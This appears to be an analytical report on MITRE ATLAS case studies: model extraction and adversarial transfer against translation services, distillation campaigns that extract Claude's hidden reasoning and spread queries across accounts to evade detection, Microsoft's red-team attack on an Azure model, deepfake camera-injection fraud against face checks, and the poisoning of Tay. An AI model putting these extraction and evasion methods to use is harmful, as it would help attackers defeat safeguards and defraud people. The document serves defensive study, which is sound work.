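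| Attack | Result | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flip | Worked on the copy | 87.5% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Targeted flip | Transfer rate | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| Malicious nonsense | Worked on the copy | 88.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Malicious nonsense | Transfer rate | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

For any one sentence, the chance of flipping the chosen word in Google's translation was about 19% (22.0% of 87.5%). An attacker who doesn't care which sentence works has a much higher chance of success if they prepare several on the copy. If the outcomes were independent, five flips that had worked on the copy would give a 71% chance of at least one success against Google.

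The fixed phrases were more reliable. The researchers tested each on one service because checking the results took a lot of manual work. With one phrase added to the input, Systran's translations scored 5.46 BLEU against its earlier translations, so almost nothing of the original translations remained, while random additions of the same length left scores of about 60. The other phrase made Bing drop the text after it in 76 of 100 cases.

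An attacker can also fool a translation service without copying it. *Translate your gibberish* (2023) describes a gradient-free attack on Google, DeepL and Yandex translations between Russian and English that uses only the services' outputs. This direct search avoids the millions of queries needed to train a copy, but the attacker has to query the real service throughout. With a copy, most of the queries come at the beginning and look like ordinary translation requests.

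### Why the errors transfer

Models learn patterns from their training data that don't always hold, and an adversarial input exploits one of them. Two models trained on similar text learn many of the same faulty patterns, so an input that misleads one may mislead the other. A copy should share even more of them, because it learns the target's regular mistranslations along with its correct translations.

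To test whether copying made a difference, the researchers also attacked a model of the same design that they had trained on WMT14's human translations. Attacks prepared on this model transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, about half the rate for attacks prepared on the copy. Copying therefore helped, but part of the transfer came from ordinary similarity between translation models.

The researchers also used BLEU to compare each copy's translations with those of the service. The scores were 65.6 for Google, 67.7 for Bing and 69.0 for Systran. In the rehearsal, two models trained on the same data from different random starting points had scored 62.1 against each other. The rehearsal used a different test and translated from German to English, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests the copies resembled their targets unusually closely.

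Attacks did not transfer more often from copies that more closely resembled their services. Google's copy was the least similar of the three but had the highest transfer rate for nonsense inputs. The BLEU comparison used normal sentences, while the attack search is designed to produce strange ones, on which the copy had little chance to learn the service's behavior. This is probably also why most of the attacks failed to transfer.

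### A defence and its price

Wallace and colleagues proposed that a service should sometimes return a different translation, good enough for a customer but misleading for anyone training a copy. For each request, the service generates 100 alternatives and discards those too far from its original answer. It then estimates how each remaining one would change a copy's parameters during training, and returns the one whose change differs most in direction from the original's. The service doesn't have the attacker's copy, so it makes the estimate with ten saved versions of its own model. If no alternative is both close enough and misleading enough, the service returns the original, which happened for well over half of the sentences.

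In a test on the researchers' own models, the defence lowered the copy's score from 34.5 to 32.7 and the service's from 34.6 to 33.8. This put the service about one point ahead of its copy but lowered translation quality for every customer by 0.8 points, more than the 0.5-point gap between Google and its undefended copy on news. The service would also have to generate and assess 100 translations for each one it delivered.

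The defence also reduced adversarial transfer, from 38% to between 27% and 32.5%, depending on how far the alternatives could depart from the original. Attacks transferred 11.5% of the time even between two models trained on separate halves of a dataset, so the defence couldn't be expected to reduce transfer to zero. The researchers tested it only against a copy with the same design and source text as the target, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who used a different design or source text.

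### Staging or Exfiltration

ATLAS classifies copying a model through its interface according to the attacker's purpose. It falls under AI Attack Staging if the attacker trains a proxy to prepare another attack, and under Exfiltration if the attacker wants the copy for its own value. The queries, saved answers and training can be identical in both cases.

The Berkeley team demonstrated both uses. MITRE coded training the copies as Staging and the loss of intellectual property as Impact, so the sequence has no Exfiltration step, although the researchers ended up with working copies outside the owners' control. A count of copied models based on Exfiltration steps in ATLAS would therefore miss this case. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, files it under both model theft and adversarial examples.

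The term also fits this case less well than it fits an ordinary theft. Microsoft's red team took a model file from the company's network, whereas Google's parameters never left its servers. The Berkeley copy had different parameters that produced similar translations. A company that watches only for large files leaving its network would not detect this kind of copying.

### Language-model copying in 2025 and 2026

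AI companies now report copying on a much larger scale, which they call distillation attacks. According to TechInformed, OpenAI opened an investigation with Microsoft soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American models. That month Google reported an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

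The figures of 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges in the ATLAS case on Claude come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers more companies and gives higher counts.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
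| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The Alibaba figure is much higher than the one Anthropic gave in June. In a letter to US senators that month, Anthropic counted nearly 29 million exchanges from 25,000 accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Traffic may have grown enough to explain the difference, since it peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, but Anthropic may also have traced more of the accounts to Alibaba by September.

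An exchange with a language model can be far longer than a sentence for translation, so these totals are hard to compare with Berkeley's 4.5 million. The aim also differs, because the companies already had capable models and wanted to improve them in particular areas, such as coding and using software tools. Some also used Claude to grade their own models' answers, which helps with training but doesn't copy anything directly.

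### Stages of a distillation campaign

Most of the visible preparation falls under Resource Development. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards and resell the access. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. Just Security reported that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. Anthropic reported that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company.

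AI Model Access then looks like ordinary use, and the attacker needs a large supply of realistic queries. The Berkeley team took its sentences from a public dataset. According to Anthropic, Moonshot used its own customers' requests, forwarding almost 300,000 of them to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts. It showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

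The AI Attack Staging in these campaigns mostly targeted Claude's reasoning, the text a model writes while working out an answer. Developers hide or summarise this text because it is more useful for training than the answer alone. One company sent over 12,000 trial requests, each trying a different way to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the company used the successful methods in a larger campaign.

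OpenAI found a way around this protection in its own models. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and got the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* emphasizes that the attackers did not break the encryption or enter a database. Anthropic describes Moonshot and DeepSeek using a similar method on Claude.

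Spreading queries over many accounts also serves Defense Evasion. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, which would hardly stand out in any single account. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, the number of users had reached 15,000.

Collecting the reasoning for a rival model is Exfiltration, because the attackers want the material itself. Impact follows when they train on it. Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts for versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen model. Anthropic does not report a second round like Berkeley's, in which the attacker uses the trained model to find inputs that fool the original. The transfer results suggest this could work to some extent, but a model that has learned only some of Claude's abilities would probably be a weaker proxy than a near-complete copy of a translator.

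Some companies can skip most of these stages. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. It didn't need to query Claude for that part of its training data, so blocking its accounts would not have kept it from getting the transcripts.

### How strong the evidence is

The counts come from the companies whose models were targeted, and outsiders can't check them against the original records. Anthropic says it identified the companies responsible from network addresses, account data and shared infrastructure, in some cases with help from other firms. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. OpenAI linked a core part of the July campaign to people working for Moonshot but, as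 Johnson noted, published no technical evidence.

In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models and call the practice the core of the companies' development strategy. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

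The advisory also says that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In July, Shen (2026) had reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for US claims about Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt on Fable that Zhipu abandoned.

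*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who formerly led a research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic later accused too. Tian calls the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and points out that distillation is common across the industry. Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts and stolen cards.

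### Newer defences against copying

The three agencies recommend that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This is similar to the Berkeley defence, except that ordinary customers would still get the original answers if the company could tell them apart from distillers. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes transcripts less useful for training. It has also restricted new accounts' ability to edit the text before the reasoning in a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal that reasoning.

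Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut data harvesting by around 90 to 99%. If Alibaba's traffic fell by 90% from its peak, it would still be about 300,000 exchanges a day, twice the total Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

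## Microsoft's red-team attack on its own Azure service

Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out an authorised attack on an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform, in an exercise that MITRE dates to 2020. The team entered the company's network, took a model file and training data, and used them to prepare inputs that misled the running service. They aimed to disrupt the service and succeeded, according to MITRE's record (AML.CS0010). The Berkeley researchers, by contrast, had trained copies of three translation services because they couldn't get at the original models.

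### From a login to a misled model

MITRE divides the exercise into eight steps. The team began with Reconnaissance, gathering information about the target model. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) reports that this information included Microsoft's publications on model architectures and open-source models. An intruder can learn from such material what kind of model to expect, and so what kind of file to look for.

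The team used a valid account to gain Initial Access. This let them enter the network without exploiting a software flaw, and security staff find it harder to spot an intruder who uses a genuine login. MITRE doesn't say how the team got the account. A real attacker would probably have had to steal or buy one, which would add at least one stage to the attack.

Inside the network, the team found the model file and the training data it needed (Collection) and moved both out by what MITRE calls "traditional means" (Exfiltration). Up to this point, an intruder stealing other valuable files, such as a customer list, might have used the same four tactics.

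The team then used the files to craft misleading inputs offline, away from any monitoring on the service (AI Attack Staging). It reached the running model through an exposed API, an interface that lets other programs send requests (AI Model Access). It submitted the inputs to check that they worked on the production system (AI Attack Staging), then replayed them to achieve its goal (Impact).

MITRE classifies five of the eight steps under tactics that ATLAS borrowed from ATT&CK, and the other three under AI-specific tactics. A tactic's origin doesn't determine what skills a step needs. Impact comes from ATT&CK, but the technique MITRE chose for it here, Evade AI Model, only works against a model. Any programmer could send a request to the API, although that step falls under an AI-specific tactic.

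In Security Unlocked's *A Day in the Life of a Microsoft Principal Architect* (2021), Hyrum Anderson, who led Microsoft's red team for machine learning, described how specialists divided the work in an early exercise. Colleagues from the Azure red team searched for anything that looked like a model, Anderson worked out how to break it, and they completed the operation. Anderson didn't name the exercise but said that parts of it were already public. This division of work fits MITRE's sequence, which starts with ordinary intrusion steps and puts most of the machine-learning work later.

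### What the stolen files gave the team

Tidjon and Khomh call an attack white-box if the attacker can read or change at least some of the victim's assets, such as the model, code and datasets. By that definition, the exercise became a white-box attack at the Collection step, before the first query to the service in MITRE's account.

To see the advantage, let *s*(*x*) be a score that the attacker wants to raise, where the input *x* has *n* numerical features. The attacker needs to know how the score responds to each feature. With queries alone, the simplest method is to change one feature at a time by a small amount *h* and compare the scores:

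∂*s*/∂*xᵢ* ≈ (*s*(*x* + *h* *eᵢ*) − *s*(*x*)) / *h*,

where *eᵢ* stands for a change in feature *i* only. One round of this takes *n* + 1 queries. For an input with 1,000 features and a search of 50 rounds, the total is 50,050. Attackers have more economical methods, but these also query the live service, and the search becomes harder if the service returns only decisions without scores.

An attacker who has a neural network's file can calculate all *n* values together on a private computer, without querying the service. Tidjon and Khomh could not determine what type of model the Azure team attacked. Even if this calculation was impossible for that type, the team could have run the model as often as it liked. Microsoft similarly warns, in its guidance on rating flaws in AI systems, that someone who extracts a copy of a model can develop attacks on the production version entirely offline.

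Having the model file also removed much of the uncertainty about whether attacks would transfer to the real service. Most of the word-changing attacks that worked on Berkeley's copies failed on the real translation services, but Microsoft's team could test its inputs on the target model itself. An input that fools the model in the file should also fool the service, unless the owner has since retrained the model or the service processes inputs differently before scoring them. The test on the production system would have revealed such a difference.

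The training data also shows an attacker what ordinary inputs look like, which helps them choose inputs that won't stand out. An attacker who finds only the data can train a proxy model on it.

The team only had to read these files. With permission to change them, it could have poisoned the model, but MITRE's account doesn't mention any changes. Tidjon and Khomh describe the crafted inputs as poisoning when they list the harm done. But the inputs didn't change the training data, so by the usual definition this was evasion.

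Two other exercises that MITRE dates to 2020 had different starting points. Microsoft's Azure Red Team attacked a new product for running AI on equipment outside the central data centres ("at the edge"). MITRE's own red team used a printed pattern to fool a commercial face-identification service.

| Target | What the team obtained | How it prepared the inputs | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure service | Model file and training data from the network | Optimised them on the stolen model | 8 |
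| Microsoft edge product | Public model on which the product was based | Used an automated system to keep altering an image | 5 |
| Face-identification service | Account for the service's API, and public data | Optimised a pattern on a proxy model trained on the public data | 10 |

MITRE lists the technique Valid Accounts for both the Azure and the face-identification exercises. The Azure account gave the team access to a network that held the model. The face-identification account only let the team send queries, so that team had to train a proxy model. The edge team didn't need to break in because it could download the base model. A secure network therefore protects a company less if its product is built on a public model than if its model exists only inside that network.

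### Six phases or eight

Tidjon and Khomh divide the Azure exercise into six phases. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) divides it into eight, adding phases for extracting the files and checking the live system. These eight phases match the eight steps in MITRE's current record. The table uses the current tactic names, with the AI-specific ones in bold.

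| What the team did | Tidjon and Khomh | Foundjem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gathered information about the model | 1. Reconnaissance | 1. Reconnaissance |
| Entered the network with a valid account | 2. Initial Access | 2. Initial Access |
| Found the model file and training data | 3. Collection | 3. Collection |
| Moved the files out | No separate phase | 4. Exfiltration |
| Crafted inputs offline | 4. **AI Attack Staging** | 5. **AI Attack Staging** |
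| Reached the live model through the API | 5. **AI Model Access** | 6. **AI Model Access** |
| Tested the inputs on the live model | No separate phase | 7. **AI Attack Staging** |
| Replayed the inputs to disrupt the service | 6. Impact | 8. Impact |

Only the eight-phase coding includes a model theft, so an analyst counting such thefts would include the exercise under that coding but not the other.

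In the eight-phase version, the team also returns to preparation after reaching the live model. This version includes a round of test queries, which monitoring might detect before the final attack. In the six-phase version, the team goes straight from gaining access to causing harm, so a defender might conclude that there was no time to react in between.

The sequences differ even more in which tactic follows which. The six-phase sequence has five transitions between tactics and the eight-phase sequence has seven, but they share only three: Reconnaissance to Initial Access, Initial Access to Collection, and AI Attack Staging to AI Model Access. They also have different tactics immediately before Impact.

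This was not a dispute between rival groups, since Tidjon and Khomh are also among the four authors of the later study. They probably worked from different versions of MITRE's text. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the catalogue that became ATLAS, describes the exercise in four steps:

- The team gathered information about the model.
- It used a valid account to find the model file and training data.
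- It searched offline for misleading inputs.
- It replayed them through an exposed API, which helped it reach its goal.

The valid-account step includes both Initial Access and Collection, and the API step includes both AI Model Access and Impact. Splitting those two steps gives the six phases of 2022. The page does not mention moving the files out or testing the inputs before the final attack.

MITRE later revised its account. The old page listed executing code through an API among the ordinary techniques, but a copy of the summary that AVID published on 31 March 2023 lists exfiltrating data instead. The accounts of other early cases also grew longer. Tidjon and Khomh record two stages for the ProofPoint exercise, which now has five steps in MITRE's file.

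MITRE may have learned more from Microsoft, or it may have spelled out what the old text implied. The team prepared the attack offline, which suggests it had already moved the files elsewhere, so a separate Exfiltration step is reasonable. The boundary between testing and Impact is less clear, because the team sent the same inputs through the same API both times and only its purpose had changed. If the test worked, it had already misled the production model.

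MITRE labeled the final step Evade AI Model, which describes how the team achieved its goal of disrupting the service. ATLAS also has a denial-of-service technique under Impact, and an analyst more interested in the result could reasonably have chosen that label or listed both.

AVID files the case under software vulnerability, information leak and adversarial example. These labels cover both the intrusion and the misleading inputs. They avoid the argument over six or eight phases because they have no order, but they don't show that the team needed the leaked files to prepare the inputs.

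### What Microsoft did not disclose

The case record omits which service the team attacked, what its model decided, how the misleading inputs differed from ordinary ones and what form the disruption took. It also leaves out the length of the exercise, the number of queries, the share of inputs that worked and whether Microsoft's defenders noticed anything. The old page lists its source as "None", and MITRE's current record has no references, so the phases in both studies rest on a few sentences of summary, with no technical report to check them against.

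Anderson may have described the same exercise at a security conference on 2 February 2021. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* describes the talk but doesn't link it to the ATLAS case. The target was an internal model that assigned programs submitted by users through a web portal to physical machines.

The red team started with valid credentials, assuming an attacker could get them by phishing or from a reused password. It found that anyone could view the training data and important parts of the process that collected it. The team used these to build its own version of the model. Anderson called it a "poor man's" replica and thought it was probably not identical to the original. The team worked offline because it didn't know what logging or monitoring the real service had.

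The team used the replica to look for requests that would make the model overload a machine. The team then logged in through a different account, submitted such requests and ran programs that used as much processing power and memory as possible. Other users' programs on the same machine lost service. The model's bad allocation decision led to the overload, which would explain how misleading a model can disrupt a service.

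The valid account, the offline preparation and the disruption in Anderson's version match MITRE's record, but the replica doesn't, because in MITRE's version the team took the actual model file. If both accounts describe one exercise, one is wrong or incomplete on the point that matters most for classifying it. An analyst working from Anderson's version would code the training of a proxy model under AI Attack Staging and would have no reason to record model theft. The label "white-box" would also be doubtful, because the team would have had the training data but not the model's parameters.

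In either version, the team depended on overly broad permissions. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, concluded from a red-team exercise at Microsoft that access control and permissions are the most significant safeguard for systems that use machine learning. Stricter file permissions would have limited the Azure team to queries or to a proxy trained on public data.

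Anderson told Security Unlocked in June 2021 that real attackers were not yet widely using algorithms to search for misleading inputs. People who wanted to get forbidden posts past a content filter, for example, could guess and try again, often without knowing that the filter used a model. Anderson expected attackers to start using algorithms once better defences made guessing less productive, but couldn't say whether that would take one year or five.

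## Camera-feed fraud against face recognition in China

From 2018, fraudsters in Shanghai got past government face checks by sending prepared videos in place of the picture from a phone's camera. This let them register shell companies, which exist only on paper, and issue false tax invoices. MITRE lists the case (AML.CS0004) as an incident, whereas the attacks on Cylance, the translation services and Azure were all exercises. The fraudsters bought most of what they needed. They used no algorithm to search for inputs that would mislead the model, which fits Anderson's 2021 description of real attackers.

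### How the fraud worked

China's tax authority uses invoices to track payments and detect tax evasion. A company that buys a false invoice can record an expense it never had. The Shanghai group needed companies to issue such invoices, and a government platform checked the face of the person registering each company.

The most detailed account is 兰 (2021), *人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*, an article in the state newspaper Xinhua Daily Telegraph. Some members of the group specialised in passing face checks. They bought other people's identity details and high-resolution portraits for 30 yuan (about $5) a set, then used an app to turn each portrait into a video of the person nodding, shaking their head, blinking and opening their mouth. Face checks require such movements to make sure that a living person is present, which is known as liveness detection.

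The group played the video on a modified phone. When the face check began, the camera did not start, and the app received the video instead. According to one suspect, the system treated the video as live footage of the real person.

The group also got past the face check in a widely used app for managing electronic business licences. It then added a clerk's identity to a company's licence, which let the people issuing invoices use the licence as that clerk. MITRE's summary mentions only the tax system, but according to 兰, the group had to pass checks in at least two places.

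### The sums and the legal outcome

MITRE reports that two individuals fraudulently collected $77 million, but that figure is almost certainly the face value of the false invoices. Someone who sells a false invoice receives a fee, normally a small part of its face value. 兰 reports that several defendants issued invoices totaling more than 500 million yuan, including tax. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives the value of the invoices as $76.2 million and puts the group's gains only at "millions of yuan".

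In January 2021, Shanghai prosecutors announced that they had prosecuted two people surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018. The authorities held those who defeated the face checks criminally liable for infringing citizens' personal information, according to *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (袁, 2021), a newspaper report of 1 October on a press conference by prosecutors in the city's Hongkou District. The report gives no names or sentences, so it doesn't show whether Wu and Zhou were among those held liable or how the invoice charges ended.

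### Two versions of the stage sequence

Tidjon and Khomh recorded five stages in 2022, and MITRE's current file has eight steps. Tidjon and Khomh list only the tactics, so the table matches each tactic to the actions it fits best. The numbers show the order in each version.

| What the attackers did | Tidjon and Khomh | MITRE, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought identity details and portraits | 2. Collection | 1. Reconnaissance |
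| Registered accounts in the victims' names | No separate stage | 2. Resource Development |
| Bought modified phones | 1. Resource Development | 3. Resource Development |
| Obtained a modified Android system and a virtual camera app | 1. Resource Development | 4. Resource Development |
| Obtained software to animate the portraits | 3. Resource Development | 5. Resource Development |
| Sent the video to the face check | 4. AI Model Access | 6. AI Model Access |
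| Passed the check as the victim | No separate stage | 7. Initial Access |
| Issued false invoices | 5. Impact | 8. Impact |

The portraits don't fit perfectly under Collection or Reconnaissance. Collection usually happens inside a system the attacker has already entered, but these portraits came from a black market. Buying them was hardly Reconnaissance either, because they contained no information about the face check. An analyst could reasonably have put them under Resource Development with the other purchases, which would have placed five of the eight steps under that tactic.

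Initial Access is a useful addition because it marks the point when the model accepted the attackers' video, which gave them rights in the system behind the model. Before that, they could send the model a video but had no such rights. The five-stage version goes straight from reaching the model to the false invoices, so it leaves out the face check's failure.

### What the attackers bought

The number of Resource Development steps in an attack doesn't measure how much skill it took, because the tactic includes both the skilled reverse engineering in the Cylance case and the attackers' purchases in the Shanghai case.

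A seller offered 兰 a modified phone for 1,650 yuan, about $250, and promised that every app on it would skip the face check once the buyer loaded a video. Two years later, *The Living Dead* (Wang, 2023), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, listed almost the same black-market prices: $5 for a portrait with identity details and $250 for a prepared phone. Animation software with video lessons cost another $300, bringing the total for a beginner to $555.

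The Shanghai group also did face checks for other people, charging 25 to 300 yuan each. At 300 yuan, after paying 30 yuan for each portrait, it would have earned back the cost of a 1,650-yuan phone in seven jobs. The lowest price was less than the cost of a portrait, so some customers probably supplied their own. A manager at a security company told 兰 about employees who paid hackers 30 yuan a month to clock in for them through their employers' face-recognition apps.

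Buying the phone also made practical sense. PromptRiskDB's *Consumer Hardware*, a copy of the ATLAS entry for this technique, notes that attackers have complete control over hardware they own and that it can be hard to trace. It lists no defence against the purchase, which the victim cannot see.

### Whether AI Attack Staging is missing

Neither version includes AI Attack Staging, although the group made synthetic videos to get past a model. MITRE records that the attackers obtained the animation software but lists no step for using it.

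The staging tactic could reasonably be left out here. Staging means tailoring an attack to its target, as the Berkeley researchers did with Google Translate. The Shanghai group had no proxy model and, as far as the published accounts show, did not adjust its videos to any particular model. The same method worked on apps for government services, security, payments and shopping.

But the videos did contain the movements that face checks ask for, so the group had prepared them for this type of check. According to PromptRiskDB, ATLAS has also since added a technique called Generate Deepfakes under AI Attack Staging. A deepfake is a realistic but false image, video or recording of a person made with AI, so an animated portrait of a stranger qualifies. Leaving out a Staging step made sense under the narrower reading of 2022, but the case should now have one between obtaining the software and sending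 the video. MITRE edited the case's entry as recently as March 2026, and the July file still has no such step.

### What the face check assumed

A face check of this kind usually makes two decisions. Let *v* be the video that the service receives and *r* the reference photograph for the claimed identity. The service accepts the user if

*m*(*v*, *r*) ≥ τ and *l*(*v*) ≥ λ,

where *m* measures how closely the two faces match, *l* measures how much the video looks like a living person, and τ and λ are the minimum scores. The service wants to know whether the person holding the phone is the person in *r*. The two scores can establish this only if *v* is a live recording from the phone's camera, and neither score tests that.

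In Shanghai, the face in *v* was the victim's, because the group had made the video from the victim's portrait. The high match score was therefore correct, and a more accurate recognition model would still have accepted the video. The liveness test, however, gave the wrong result. A better test might have detected the artificial movements, but an attacker with a genuine recording of the victim making the same movements could have sent that instead.

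*Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) examines systems in which a phone takes the pictures and a trusted server checks them. The company controls the server, but the phone belongs to the user, who may be the attacker.

The usual labels for attacks on models, "targeted" and "untargeted", also fit this fraud poorly, because both describe misclassification and the recognition model had identified the face correctly. Tidjon and Khomh call the attack untargeted, meaning that the attacker would accept any wrong answer from the model. "Targeted" seems closer, since the fraudsters needed the system to accept them as one particular person.

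In an experiment that 兰 describes, researchers at RealAI, a company with roots at Tsinghua University, used an algorithm and one photograph of the victim to design a pair of glasses. A person wearing them unlocked 19 models of smartphone in 15 minutes and passed face checks in more than ten financial and government apps. Unlike in camera-feed fraud, the camera was working normally and the recognition model made the mistake, so a better model would have helped.

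In the ID.me case, the system again matched the faces correctly, but it accepted forged driving licences as genuine. The fraudster put photographs of himself in wigs on the licences, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. MITRE reports that he filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and received at least $3.4 million. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

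### Injected deepfakes since 2024

Security companies now call the Shanghai method an injection attack. They distinguish it from a presentation attack, in which someone holds a picture, screen or mask up to a working camera. Two later ATLAS cases involve injection attacks on "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which financial companies use to verify new customers.

The first is ProKYC, a tool that researchers at the security company Cato Networks found on sale to criminals in October 2024. It combines most of what the Shanghai group bought separately. Mindplex reports that a subscription cost $629 a year and included facial animation, a simulated camera and a simulated phone. The tool could also create a fictitious customer, so a buyer no longer needed a stolen portrait. In a demonstration, it produced a false Australian passport and a matching video, which passed the checks of the cryptocurrency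 exchange Bybit.

PromptRiskDB's *ProKYC* lists nine steps for the case, and their tactics include Resource Development and AI Attack Staging. ATLAS classes the case as an incident. The OECD's *Deepfake Tool ProKYC Exploited for Crypto Exchange Fraud* (2024) goes further and describes active misuse that led directly to financial harm, though it marks its summary as AI-generated. The Bybit demonstration shows that the tool could work, but not how often criminals succeeded with it.

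The second case is an exercise by the red team of iProov, a company that sells identity checks. The researchers swapped a victim's face onto live video and used a virtual camera app to send the result to a know-your-customer (KYC) check. PromptRiskDB's *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification* ends with Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact. MITRE coded Defense Evasion because the researchers were now using the account under the victim's identity, so their activity would look like the victim's. The Impact step is hypothetical, since the researchers could have caused financial harm but did not.

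The Shanghai method uses a prepared video with a fixed set of movements, so a service could try to catch it by asking for unexpected movements in a random order. A live face swap removes this limit because the attacker makes the requested movement and the software transfers it to the victim's face. SecurityBrief, reporting on the case in December 2025, wrote that deepfake tools could now reproduce the facial motion such checks expect.

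### The scale of the fraud

*Deepfake Identity Fraud*, an article from the security professionals' association ASIS International, estimates that live face swaps made up 17.6% of deepfake fraud in 2025 and forged documents 11.9%. These shares don't show how many frauds took place. They also don't measure injection directly, because a criminal can show a face swap to a real camera or send it straight to the software.

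The same article forecasts that document deepfakes will grow by 3,892% in 2026, to about 40 times their 2025 level. If other kinds of deepfake fraud stayed constant, document deepfakes would make up about 84% of all deepfake fraud. A forecast alone is not enough evidence for such a large change in one year.

The face checks were meant to hinder the issuing of false VAT invoices. *China steps up fight against tax-related crimes* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities identified 7.38 million such invoices in two years and inspected more than 130,000 companies suspected of issuing them. The invoice total includes false invoices from companies with genuine owners, who did not need to defeat a face check.

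### Checking where the video came from

For deepfakes, ATLAS recommends detection software and additional sensors, such as infrared depth cameras. Detection software looks for signs that a video is artificial, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who injects a genuine recording. A depth camera makes the attack harder because the false face also needs a convincing shape. But the phone reports the depth measurements, so an attacker who controls the phone may be able to replace those too.

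Cao Liang, a security expert at the Chinese technology company H3C, suggested to 兰 that phone makers build in a security module to stop software from bypassing or taking over the camera. This addresses the false assumption directly. But the Shanghai group used phones with a modified operating system, so a service would also have to reject any phone whose software it couldn't verify as unmodified. That would probably shut out some honest customers with old phones.

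iProov recommends choosing suppliers that have passed tests under CEN 18099, a European standard for resisting injection attacks, according to InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* (2025). iProov has a commercial interest in this advice, but a buyer does need such a test. A supplier's accuracy at matching faces gives no information about whether its product can recognise a false camera.

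## Poisoned learning: the Tay chatbot and VirusTotal

In two of the oldest ATLAS cases, attackers targeted the data a system learned from, whereas the Shanghai fraudsters deceived a face check without changing its model. In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write abuse. In a case that MITRE dates to 2020, someone uploaded altered ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files with many antivirus products and shares the results. MITRE lists both as incidents (AML.CS0009 and AML.CS0002) and breaks each into four steps.

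| Step | Tay | VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Model Access: users talked to Tay on Twitter | Resource Development: the attacker obtained a program that rewrites code |
| 2 | Initial Access: the conversations became training data | AI Attack Staging: the attacker made altered copies of a ransomware file |
| 3 | Persistence: repeated abuse skewed the data | Initial Access: the attacker uploaded the copies |
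| 4 | Impact: Tay abused other users | Persistence: the copies entered the data that detectors learn from |

### Tay

Microsoft designed Tay to write like a good-natured young American woman and launched it on 23 March 2016. The company had added filters and tested the bot with a small group of users, according to The Next Web (2016). MITRE names users of the message board 4chan as the attackers. Microsoft took Tay down within 24 hours, after it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

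AI Model Access comes first in this case because anyone with a Twitter account could talk to Tay. MITRE says that Tay used its conversations as training data, so the same messages also entered the dataset. MITRE codes this as Initial Access through a supply chain compromise, since the users were in effect supplying Tay's data. The users only sent messages, and the first three steps describe where those messages went.

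How Tay learned from them is less certain. According to MITRE, the attackers used a "repeat after me" command that made Tay repeat anything. Repeating a sentence on request takes no learning, so the case counts as poisoning only if the abuse affected Tay's later replies to other people. MITRE says it did, and eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay first parroting users and later producing offensive tweets of its own.

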